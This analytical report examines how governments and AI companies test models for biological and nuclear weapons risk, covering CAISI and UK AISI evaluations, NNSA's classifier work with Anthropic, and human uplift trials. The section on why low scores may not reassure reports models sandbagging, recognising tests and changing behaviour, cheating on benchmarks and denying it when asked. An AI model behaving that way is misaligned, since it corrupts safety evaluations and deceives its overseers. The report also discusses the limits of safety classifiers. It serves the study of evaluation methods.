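The US government has published little about its tests of AI models' biological capabilities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published only some of them. It last treated biology as a main subject in late 2024, when CAISI, then called US AISI, tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 jointly with UK AISI. Biological capabilities were one of four areas in the report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of three in the report on o1. Both times, the institutes gave the developer their findings before the model's public release.

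CAISI's later public reports mostly concern Chinese models and hardly touch on biology. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking on hacking, programming, general science and mathematics, and on how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects, none of which measured biological misuse. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also left out biology, and CAISI's publications have since stopped.

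In its assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it used for comparison. This is a fair criticism of Z.ai, but it adds little to what is known about how dangerous the model is, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and CAISI did not check the answers.

The DeepSeek evaluation gives some indication of how far open-weight models trail in science. V4 Pro was eight months behind overall, but on FrontierScience, a set of hard problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 74 percent, against 72 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was then about two months old, and 79 for GPT-5.5. The open model was much closer to the leading American models on this test than on tests of hacking or abstract reasoning.

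A small, cheap American model, GPT-5.4 mini, also scored 74, so FrontierScience may not distinguish well between strong and weaker models. It also combines biology with two other sciences. Still, the result is a further reason to doubt that estimates of lead time based on general or hacking tests apply to biology.

The limited public record does not prove that CAISI has neglected biology. NIST lists biosecurity among the center's priorities, and many of the 40 evaluations may include it. If so, officials may have more warning of biological risks than outsiders do. But the government can hardly expect DNA suppliers or hospitals to prepare for findings it has not shared with them.

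### From a test score to a person's success

Repeated tests can show a trend or compare developers, and a human baseline helps readers interpret the scores. UK AISI has published trends and baselines, but its Trends Report does not name the models, so readers cannot tell which developer's model was the most capable. CAISI names models but has said little about their abilities in biology. ReproBAIT names models and reports on their abilities in biology, but it covers only a narrow skill.

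A human baseline also depends on who took the test. Someone with four years in biosecurity policy may never have worked in a laboratory. No biologist knows every branch of the subject, so a model can outscore individual experts through breadth alone, though a specialist might still beat it easily on the part of the work that matters.

None of these tests shows whether a person would succeed at a harmful task, partly because small error rates compound over many steps. In a project with 20 steps, a beginner with a model's help might get each step right 90 percent of the time. If any error ruins the project, the chance of success is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 12 percent. At 95 percent per step, it is about 36 percent. A modest improvement in a test score could therefore triple the chance of success, but failure could still be likely even with a score that looks excellent. In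 real projects, people can improve their chances by noticing mistakes and trying again, but some steps are harder because they need equipment, materials or practiced manual skill.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised "a clear, authoritative picture" of what frontier systems can and cannot do. UK AISI was more careful, warning that scores from controlled tasks may not carry over to real settings and that the results were not a forecast. It also runs studies with human participants, which test more directly whether people can succeed.

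### Why a low score may not be reassuring

A model that fails a fair test of biological knowledge probably cannot help much with biological weapons. This is the most useful conclusion a knowledge test can support, but it holds only if the testers got the model to show everything it can do.

Results depend heavily on that effort. UK AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model, including its instructions and tools, and the model's score on a set of hacking tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. In mid-2026 UK AISI found that agents also did better when testers let them use more computing power, and that this changed how fast the leading models seemed to be improving. Both examples come from tests of agents. Written questions leave less room for such gains, but the newer biology tests use agents too.

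Testers can also do less with a model than some misusers can. UK AISI often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, does not give them as much computing power as they could use, and does not always build special software for each one. It acknowledged that its scores may understate what the models can do as a result. Someone misusing an open-weight model can fine-tune it freely and spend months working on it.

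A model may also behave differently because its surroundings look like a test. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. It found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming, but in a few cases models identified the situation as a test and changed their behavior. Models could underperform subtly when testers told them to, and the methods for detecting this worked less well on harder tasks. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent inside one of its closed test environments had worked out which organization was running it.

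Models can also score too high by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five frontier models UK AISI checked had cheated on hacking tests, and that most did not admit it when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol's lookup table shows that this also happens on biology tests. Testers can catch cheating by reading through what the models did, but this is slow when each agent runs for hours.

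Refusals can prevent testers from scoring a model. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also tried to test Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task, so their study has no score for it. Testers can avoid this only if the developer supplies a version without safeguards.

### Tests that most models now pass

Officials now learn almost nothing new when another model outscores the experts, because so many models already have. By late 2025, every frontier model UK AISI tested could beat the experts at troubleshooting. GPT-5.5 had already beaten the experts on SecureBio's knowledge tests when GPT-5.6 Sol set new records on three of the four.

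Such a test may still have served its purpose as a warning when the first model passed it, which happened in 2024 for UK AISI's biology questions. But it cannot serve as a second warning, so evaluators then need harder tests, which take time to build and have no earlier scores for comparison. SecureBio's tests of agents are an attempt at this, although it called GPT-5.5's results on them less conclusive than the model's results on the knowledge tests.

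UK AISI uses language models to grade the troubleshooting answers and laboratory plans that other models produce, which makes the highest scores somewhat less certain. When the tested model outperforms the experts who wrote the marking scheme, the grader may mark down a correct answer that is missing from the scheme or accept a wrong one that sounds authoritative. UK AISI said that checking its automated graders remained a significant part of its work.

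### Questions that outsiders cannot see

UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tests so that nobody can learn from them. Keeping the questions private also prevents developers from training a model on the answers.

The drawback is that outside scientists can't check whether the questions are realistic, whether the marking is fair, or whether the experts were the right ones. They have to trust UK AISI, much as they have to trust a company that tests itself. They would also struggle to catch a government that skewed the results because it had a political interest in a high or low score.

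ReproBAIT suggests a partial solution. Because its tasks involve legitimate research tools, the researchers could describe their method, list the score of every attempt and explain how GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong. They withheld only the identity of the commercial program. Evaluators can be more open about harmless substitute tasks like these, but the results are less relevant to the danger. Governments could also let a few independent biologists inspect the secret questions and publish an opinion on their quality.

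Companies' reports are also hard to compare because their tests differ. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) assessed three model reports from spring 2025 against STREAM, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. The three reports used three different selections from the LAB-Bench benchmark and two versions of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. These differences strengthen the case for a single public tester, but only if that tester publishes its results.

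### Epoch AI's critique

The most thorough public critique of this type of test is Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), which examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. It came out in June 2025, just after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because the company could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass harm. Most of the paper's criticisms of company tests also apply to government tests of the same type.

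Ho and Berg found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored close to the maximum on two of the three most common public sets. They also doubted that some questions measured anything a misuser would need. For example, one set tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published laboratory instructions, but a misuser could look up the correct version.

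They argued that a poor score is good evidence that a model adds little danger, but a good score is "highly ambiguous" because real work is much messier than a test. By this reasoning, the tests were useful when models were weak but have become less so as models have improved.

Ho and Berg's second complaint was that companies published too little detail. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25 percent, and the company's threshold for serious concern was five times that baseline, which taken literally would be 125 percent. Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores, so readers could not tell whether the threshold was reachable. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy prevents misuse, but they did not accept that this explained such omissions. They found no published information about biological tests from four of the eight companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba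 and DeepSeek.

Finally, the tests did not address what skeptics consider the main obstacles, hands-on skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. In a related objection, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) had called for more precise accounts of how a model would increase the risk of physical harm, and for properly controlled experiments in realistic conditions. It advised policymakers against requiring tests that lacked a sound basis in theory or method.

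### How evaluators have replied

Evaluators have acknowledged that knowledge tests have limits. UK AISI wrote that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" for a model to match the laboratory support of a PhD researcher, so it also tests planning and troubleshooting. In the talk *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio evaluator said there was still a lot of uncertainty about what models can do, but argued that each test should measure one specific ability so that a set of tests covers more of the problem. This helps if the set includes the hardest parts of the work, but written tests cannot include the physical ones.

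Evaluators have questioned how much a lack of tacit knowledge, or hands-on skill, limits beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that models in a 2025 laboratory trial had often given beginners wrong advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only thing holding them back. Ho and Berg themselves thought skeptics might be overstating this obstacle, since virologists do not generally rank it far above the others.

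Some people think the tests lead companies to worry too little. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that companies have begun to set their thresholds so high that a real virologist would fall below them. A trained virologist can do serious harm, so a threshold above that person's level is too high to be a good warning. But AI Frontiers also claims that publicly available models with these skills increase biological risk by orders of magnitude, which test scores cannot establish. A virologist who scores 38 percent on a written test also has a laboratory and years of practice, which a beginner with a higher-scoring model lacks.

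Ho and Berg recommended harder tests, more openness, and regular physical laboratory studies, perhaps every six months. They expected even these studies to be open to dispute, because the results could overstate the danger if participants were given equipment that a misuser would struggle to get, or understate it if they had less time than a determined person would take.

Despite these criticisms, they concluded that Anthropic had been largely right to add safeguards. The tests had not shown that Claude Opus 4 could help an amateur make a biological weapon, but they could no longer rule this out. That may be reason enough for a company to strengthen its classifiers. A government deciding whether to spend billions on vaccines or restrict research would want stronger evidence, which question-and-answer tests are unlikely to provide.

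## Classified nuclear testing and the nuclear classifier

UK AISI publishes its biology scores but keeps the questions secret, whereas for nuclear weapons the scores are secret too. The best-documented case of nuclear weapons risk testing is NNSA's work on Anthropic's Claude models, which began in 2024. The only public figures from it are for a classifier that Anthropic later built with NNSA's help to spot worrying conversations. They measure how well the classifier sorted a few hundred test prompts, not how much Claude could help someone build a weapon.

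### Tests in a top-secret environment

NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret computing environment in April 2024. They looked for ways people could abuse the model, such as to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in such an environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, which first reported the testing that November. Anthropic had prepared the model for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services.

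Both models in this pilot were already public. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024. By November NNSA was testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had come out in June, and the pilot was to run until February 2025. Any alarming result would have come after customers had the model, although it could still have warned of what later models could do.

It is unclear whether NNSA has since received models earlier. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with a system card, a document describing the model's tests. In it, Anthropic named CAISI and UK AISI as the government bodies that tested the model before release. It described NNSA's work separately, as a formal partnership dating from February 2024, and did not say when NNSA tests each model.

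According to the same document, Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own and does not publish the results of NNSA's. To protect sensitive information, NNSA gives the company only "high-level metrics and guidance". The public doesn't receive even these, so outsiders can't tell whether the tests ever produced a warning. The classifier's existence doesn't show that they did, because NNSA would have wanted one whether it had found Claude alarmingly helpful or had found it harmless but expected the next model to be more capable.

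The higher of Anthropic's two capability thresholds for weapons concerned models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state program. Anthropic judged its models "significantly far away" from that threshold. But it relied on its partners to assess nuclear risk, and because their testing is classified, readers cannot examine the evidence for the nuclear part of that judgment.

### A list of warning signs that NNSA could share

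After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began working on safeguards. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, which it likened to an email spam filter. It announced the project in August 2025.

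Neither side could share the most realistic test material, because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. They instead used synthetic prompts, which are invented examples of what a user might write. Anthropic took sample prompts from NNSA, generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA then checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic adjusted the system in response, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* put the number of prompts at more than 300.

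This is the best public example of a government giving a company knowledge of a threat that it could not have obtained alone. It supports one premise of the case for public evaluators, that the state has something to add. But the method has a built-in weakness. NNSA could not list anything that would itself reveal a secret, so the list is most likely to omit questions that only a weapons designer would find suspicious.

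Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards, on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If the share were 10 percent, the classifier would screen only 10 of every 100 concerning conversations and, at the detection rate in the tests, flag about nine. For a misuser who had 20 such conversations, the chance of at least one flag would rise to about 86 percent, if each conversation had the same independent chance of being flagged. The real figure would probably be lower, because a classifier that misses certain wording once will probably miss it again.

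Anthropic reported that some of its own red teamers had triggered the classifier, and cited this as evidence that it worked outside the laboratory. The red teamers were sending deliberately concerning prompts in a routine exercise and did not know that the classifier was running. This was a fair blind test of whether it could recognize an obvious case in live traffic. However, someone trying to misuse the model would have more reason to be discreet, and Anthropic gave no example of catching such a person.

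### What the published figures imply

In the synthetic test, the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier labeled the other 5.2 percent of harmful conversations benign. Axios corrected an earlier version of the story, which said that the classifier had labeled benign conversations harmful.

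Anthropic did not say how many prompts of each kind it used, but the three figures together give the proportion. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a concerning prompt that the classifier had missed. Such misses made up 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts and 3.8 percent of all prompts. If c is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

c × 5.2% = 3.8%, so c = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73.

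About 73 percent of the roughly 300 prompts, or about 220, were therefore concerning, and the other 80 or so were benign. The classifier missed about 11 of the concerning prompts.

Eighty benign prompts are a small sample for estimating how often the classifier wrongly flags benign conversations. If its true false-positive rate is f, the chance that it makes no mistakes on all 80 is (1 − f)^80, which falls to 5 percent when f is about 3.7 percent. By the usual statistical standard, a perfect score is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.7 percent, or about one benign conversation in 27. The same reasoning puts the true detection rate between about 91 and 97 percent.

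Anthropic wrote that the results suggested the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The results are consistent with that claim, but the test was too small to establish it.

These ranges also depend on the test prompts resembling real conversations, which they did only in part. Anthropic acknowledged that the synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, and that real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Repeated testing and adjustment may also have inflated the scores, because a classifier adjusted to do well on one set of prompts usually does less well on new ones. Axios reported that Anthropic had used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Testing it on prompts held back until the end would have avoided the problem, but Anthropic did not say whether it had done so.

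### How many of the alarms would be real

Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but hardly any real conversations are. This difference greatly affects how likely a flagged conversation is to be concerning. Anthropic has not published how common concerning conversations are, so the following numbers are assumptions used only to illustrate the calculation.

Assume that one conversation in 100,000 is concerning, and that the classifier wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, a much better rate than the test could have proved. Ten million conversations would then include 100 concerning ones. The classifier would flag about 95 of those, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only 95 of about 10,100 flags would be correct, or roughly 1 percent. The general formula, where r is the share of conversations that are concerning and d is the detection rate, is

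share of flags that are correct = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f).

The overall accuracy of 96.2 percent is not useful here, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999 percent accurate on this hypothetical traffic.

The assumption that the false-positive rate applies to every conversation may be too harsh, since a nuclear classifier would have little reason to flag conversations about recipes or spreadsheets. Suppose instead that only conversations touching on a nuclear subject can cause false alarms, and that these make up one in 1,000 (another invented figure). The table shows how much the result changes for the same ten million conversations.

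| Assumed false-positive rate | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of all conversations | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| 3.7% of nuclear conversations | 95 | about 370 | about 20% |
| 0.1% of nuclear conversations | 95 | about 10 | about 90% |

All three rows are compatible with the published test. Anthropic could replace these guesses by publishing how many conversations the classifier has flagged in real use and how many of those were concerning.

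Even a system whose flags are 99 percent wrong can be worth running if the flags are quick to check. Doctors accept many false alarms from cancer screening because a second test can identify them. For the first row of the table, a reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged conversation would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to find the 95 real cases. A large company could pay for that work, but its staff would read thousands of innocent people's conversations.

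Anthropic has a second check, called hierarchical summarization, which reviews many flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news in 2025, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events, and the second check correctly identified them as harmless. If such a review removed 99 of every 100 false alarms and kept every real case, about half of the remaining flags in the first row would be correct. Anthropic has not published how often the review removes false alarms or how often it wrongly dismisses real cases. The second rate matters more for safety, because nobody may look at a dismissed conversation again.

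The episode also shows that the false-positive rate rises when many people ask about nuclear weapons at once. False alarms are therefore most common during an international crisis, when a missed case might do the most harm.

### Whether Claude has any secrets to reveal

Heidy Khlaaf, a sharp critic of the project, has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. In a summary from the institute, she describes Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and security theater. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it has none to reveal and the classifier guards against nothing.

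Khlaaf is right that a model cannot recite a document it has never seen. But people have worked out weapons information from public sources, as a writer did for the article in *The Progressive* in the 1970s, and a model might help someone do the same because it can collect scattered facts, do calculations and write programs. Models have rebuilt biological tools without seeing the code, which is loosely similar but does not show that a model could reconstruct a weapon design.

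The classifier could also be useful even if Claude had no valuable information about weapons to give. It flags users who seem to want help with a weapon, and they may be dangerous whatever answer they get. A flag gives early warning only if someone acts on it. Anthropic can close an account, but it would take police or intelligence services to find out whether the user has nuclear material. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it would report flagged users to NNSA or anyone else.

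NNSA is better placed than anyone to test Khlaaf's claim because its staff know the secrets and have spent at least a year trying to get Claude to produce dangerous information. If they failed, saying so would reassure the public without revealing how a weapon works, but if they succeeded, admitting it even without details might encourage others to try. If NNSA published only reassuring results, though, the public would take silence as a bad sign, which is a reason for NNSA to say nothing in either case.

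### Old physics and scarce material

A broader objection is that the basic science is old. The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in 1945, and the underlying physics has long been in university textbooks. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information. In under three years, they produced a design that the laboratory considered credible. A state that wants a weapon can hire physicists like these, so a chatbot may add little to what it can already do.

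The experiment is less reassuring about people without such training. The designers had doctorates and years to work, and a model that reduced the need for either would give some uplift. But anyone using it would still need the nuclear material. The wartime American bomb program spent most of its money on plants to produce that material, and only a small part on designing the weapon.

The AI industry's own research reached a similar conclusion. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, published in January 2026, concluded that the main obstacle for a malicious person is access to high-quality nuclear material "rather than hazardous nuclear knowledge". It suggested that testing and strengthening the security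 of nuclear sites might deserve more attention than testing AI models' capabilities.

The experts at the workshops were most worried about theft of nuclear material and sabotage of a nuclear site. They thought AI might in theory help with either by piecing together scattered public information about a site, helping to plan an attack, or producing convincing messages to deceive the staff. In their view, AI might make existing threats worse, but they did not expect it to create entirely new ones. Nuclear sites also have several independent layers of protection, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the others.

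The Forum's conclusion has a limited scope. The Forum's organizers set weapons development aside because they could make little progress on it without classified information, so they did not test how much a model could help someone who already had the material. The Forum's members also have an interest in a conclusion that puts much of the work on nuclear sites instead of on their own products. Still, the history of the bomb supports the Forum's main point.

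The scarcity of nuclear material keeps the overall risk low, but knowledge still affects it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting enough material over a decade, and then a 1 in 10 chance of building a working weapon. The overall chance is 1 in 10,000. If a model doubles the second chance, the overall chance doubles to 1 in 5,000, however well the material is guarded. The strongest case for NNSA's work is therefore that a nuclear explosion would be so destructive that even a small risk is worth reducing, provided the testing is cheap and the classifier rarely interferes with innocent users.

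The Forum's findings also suggest that tests of nuclear knowledge cover only part of the problem. Someone planning to steal nuclear material might need a model's help with hacking or deception and never mention a weapon. NNSA's indicators, which concern weapons development, might not flag such a conversation. Tests of hacking ability, which UK AISI and CAISI already publish, may measure this danger better. But a high score would not mean that a model could break into a nuclear plant, because operators often keep the most important control systems disconnected from outside networks.

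### Other developers

Anthropic hoped others would copy the arrangement. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily adopt the tool. The Forum has since set up a program on nuclear risks. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes the program as an effort to develop a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards. The Forum's January 2026 update mentioned classifiers as one possible safeguard but did not report that any other company had adopted Anthropic's.

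Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to have worked with NNSA and the national laboratories on evaluation. OpenAI used no classified information when it tested its o1 model for nuclear risk in 2024, so it could publish its conclusion that o1, with its safeguards in place, could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear weapon. The lack of classified information also left that conclusion incomplete. OpenAI warned that its tests could not cover some steps and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Energy Department.

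The National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) laboratories work with OpenAI, though mainly as users of its models. Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote that it had worked with OpenAI on projects that improved AI safety and assessed o1's reasoning. By August 2025 the laboratory was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research on a supercomputer connected to a classified network, according to NNSA's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025). Having the models on a classified network would make secret risk tests easier, but it is not evidence that anyone has run such tests.

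NNSA does not appear to have announced any risk tests in 2026 of models from developers other than Anthropic, though it may be running some without saying so. CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI allow testing in classified settings, and the Energy Department belongs to the taskforce that coordinates such work. If NNSA tests only Claude, it cannot compare developers, and supporters of a public evaluator claim such comparisons as one of its main advantages.

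### The 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 an unrelated dispute put even the work with Anthropic in doubt. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its rules against fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. On February 27 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

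Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's products. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The spokesperson did not say whether the review would spare the nuclear tests. Testing a model requires running it, so a ban on using Claude could also stop the government from testing what it can do.

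The dispute over the designation was still in court in October, when Anthropic asked a full federal appeals court to reconsider a 2–1 ruling (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Relations with civilian agencies had improved by then. Anthropic's *Partnerships* page lists a $150 million commitment that month to the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI, and an expanded agreement to supply Claude to government. Neither deal shows whether NNSA's testing has continued.

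Anthropic's public reporting on nuclear risk has become less detailed. In 2025, its weapons thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. In September 2026, the summary of catastrophic risks in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had headings for chemical and biological weapons and for the dangers of autonomous AI, but none for nuclear weapons. The summary also did not mention NNSA's testing or the classifier, though NNSA may still be testing the models and the classifier may still be running.

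## Trials that measure whether AI helps people

Written tests measure what a model can do on its own. To learn whether it makes a person more likely to succeed, evaluators have to test people. They cannot let volunteers attempt anything dangerous, so they choose a harmless task that requires similar skills, or ask for a written plan that nobody will carry out. They then divide the volunteers into two groups, ideally at random. Both groups attempt the same task with internet access, but only one can also use a model. The difference between the two groups' results is called uplift.

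These trials need an internet-only group because some beginners succeed without AI, and nobody knows beforehand how many. Volunteers also need to be assigned at random, because the most motivated might otherwise all choose the model and make it look more helpful than it is. A nuclear version of such a trial would face the same secrecy as NNSA's results, so nearly all the public evidence is about biology.

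### Trials of written work

The first two large trials appeared in January 2024. They tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), the research institute RAND asked 36 people, from beginners to experts, to plan a hypothetical attack. Compared with people who had no AI, those who used one model scored slightly worse and those who used another scored slightly better. Neither difference was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced it. The models still had their safeguards and sometimes refused to help.

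OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, though the group with more expertise gained more.

Anthropic had a clearer result in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten contractors had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources alone or a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the internet-only group, which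 contributed to the model's stricter safeguards. But in groups this small, one or two unusually able people can shift the average, and the trial graded only written plans, not the ability to carry them out. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared. One of them was OpenAI, whose 2024 study tested a much older model.

UK AISI has reported a study in which people without a scientific background wrote instructions for a virology procedure. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set compared with those who had only the internet, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds are successes divided by failures, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. UK AISI gave no success rates with the figure, but a hypothetical example shows the difference. If 20 of every 100 people in the internet-only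 group had succeeded, their odds would be 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, which means that about 54 of every 100 people with a model would have succeeded, or 2.7 times as many.

The biggest gains come from a study done entirely on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and the data company Scale AI. The study gave 57 beginners eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some problems. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without models. The other 47 had studied science and could program, and each worked either with models or without them throughout. Beginners with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four sets for which experts' scores existed. About 90 percent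 of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

These results are less alarming than they look, because most of the problem sets were multiple-choice or short-answer questions. A participant could copy a good model's answers to these and get the model's score without learning anything. Models working alone often outscored the beginners who were using them, so some participants must have ignored good answers or made them worse.

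Anthropic's newer trials involve trained people. In an April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave biologists with doctorates but no weapons background 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would ruin the work. Twelve people using Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, and their protocols were significantly better than those of six people with only the internet. Ten people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, more than the 5.6 in an earlier trial of the still older Opus 4.5. This reversal may have occurred because the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group had only three, or it may be due to chance, since trials of this size cannot reliably rank models that are close in ability.

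Even the best protocol contained two of the fatal errors. Anthropic added that there would still be a significant gap between having a perfect protocol and carrying it out, because the procedure is difficult even for experts.

Anthropic's most recent exercise with human participants, for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much the model helped. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, designed a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Anthropic reported that graders could not reliably distinguish teams with a plant disease specialist from teams with a general microbiologist. This suggests that a model can partly replace specialist knowledge in planning. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

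### Trials in a laboratory

A written plan leaves out the physical work, and only a few studies have put beginners in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, and five had only the internet. They attempted a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five with o1 finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

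This threefold difference is very weak evidence that the model helped. If the model had made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the model's group 26 percent of the time. The staff also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the model's effect even harder to measure.

Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, the volunteers worked on five harmless tasks that together model the steps of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They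 had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure, fixed in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

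The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of the group with models succeeded, against 55 percent of the internet-only group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, but this analysis was exploratory and carries less weight than the main measure. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that models lowered the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial, calls this a positive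 trend but acknowledges that it was not statistically significant.

UK AISI has also run laboratory studies. It reported that beginners with a model could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It did not say how many people took part or how an internet-only group performed, so readers cannot work out the uplift. Persistence may also explain the link between use and success, since more persistent people may use the model more and succeed more often. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell-growing task and found that heavier users did no better.

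### What the laboratory trial could have detected

The power of a trial is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Active Site assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet-only group and 40.4 percent of the group with models would complete the core tasks. About 75 people per group would have given a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference that large. But the tasks proved much harder than expected, and a trial can miss a large effect by chance when only a handful of people finish.

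A standard formula shows how large. Let p₁ be the true success rate without a model, p₂ the rate with one, and n the number of people in each group. For an 80 percent chance of a significant result, the difference must satisfy

p₂ − p₁ ≥ 2.8 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n].

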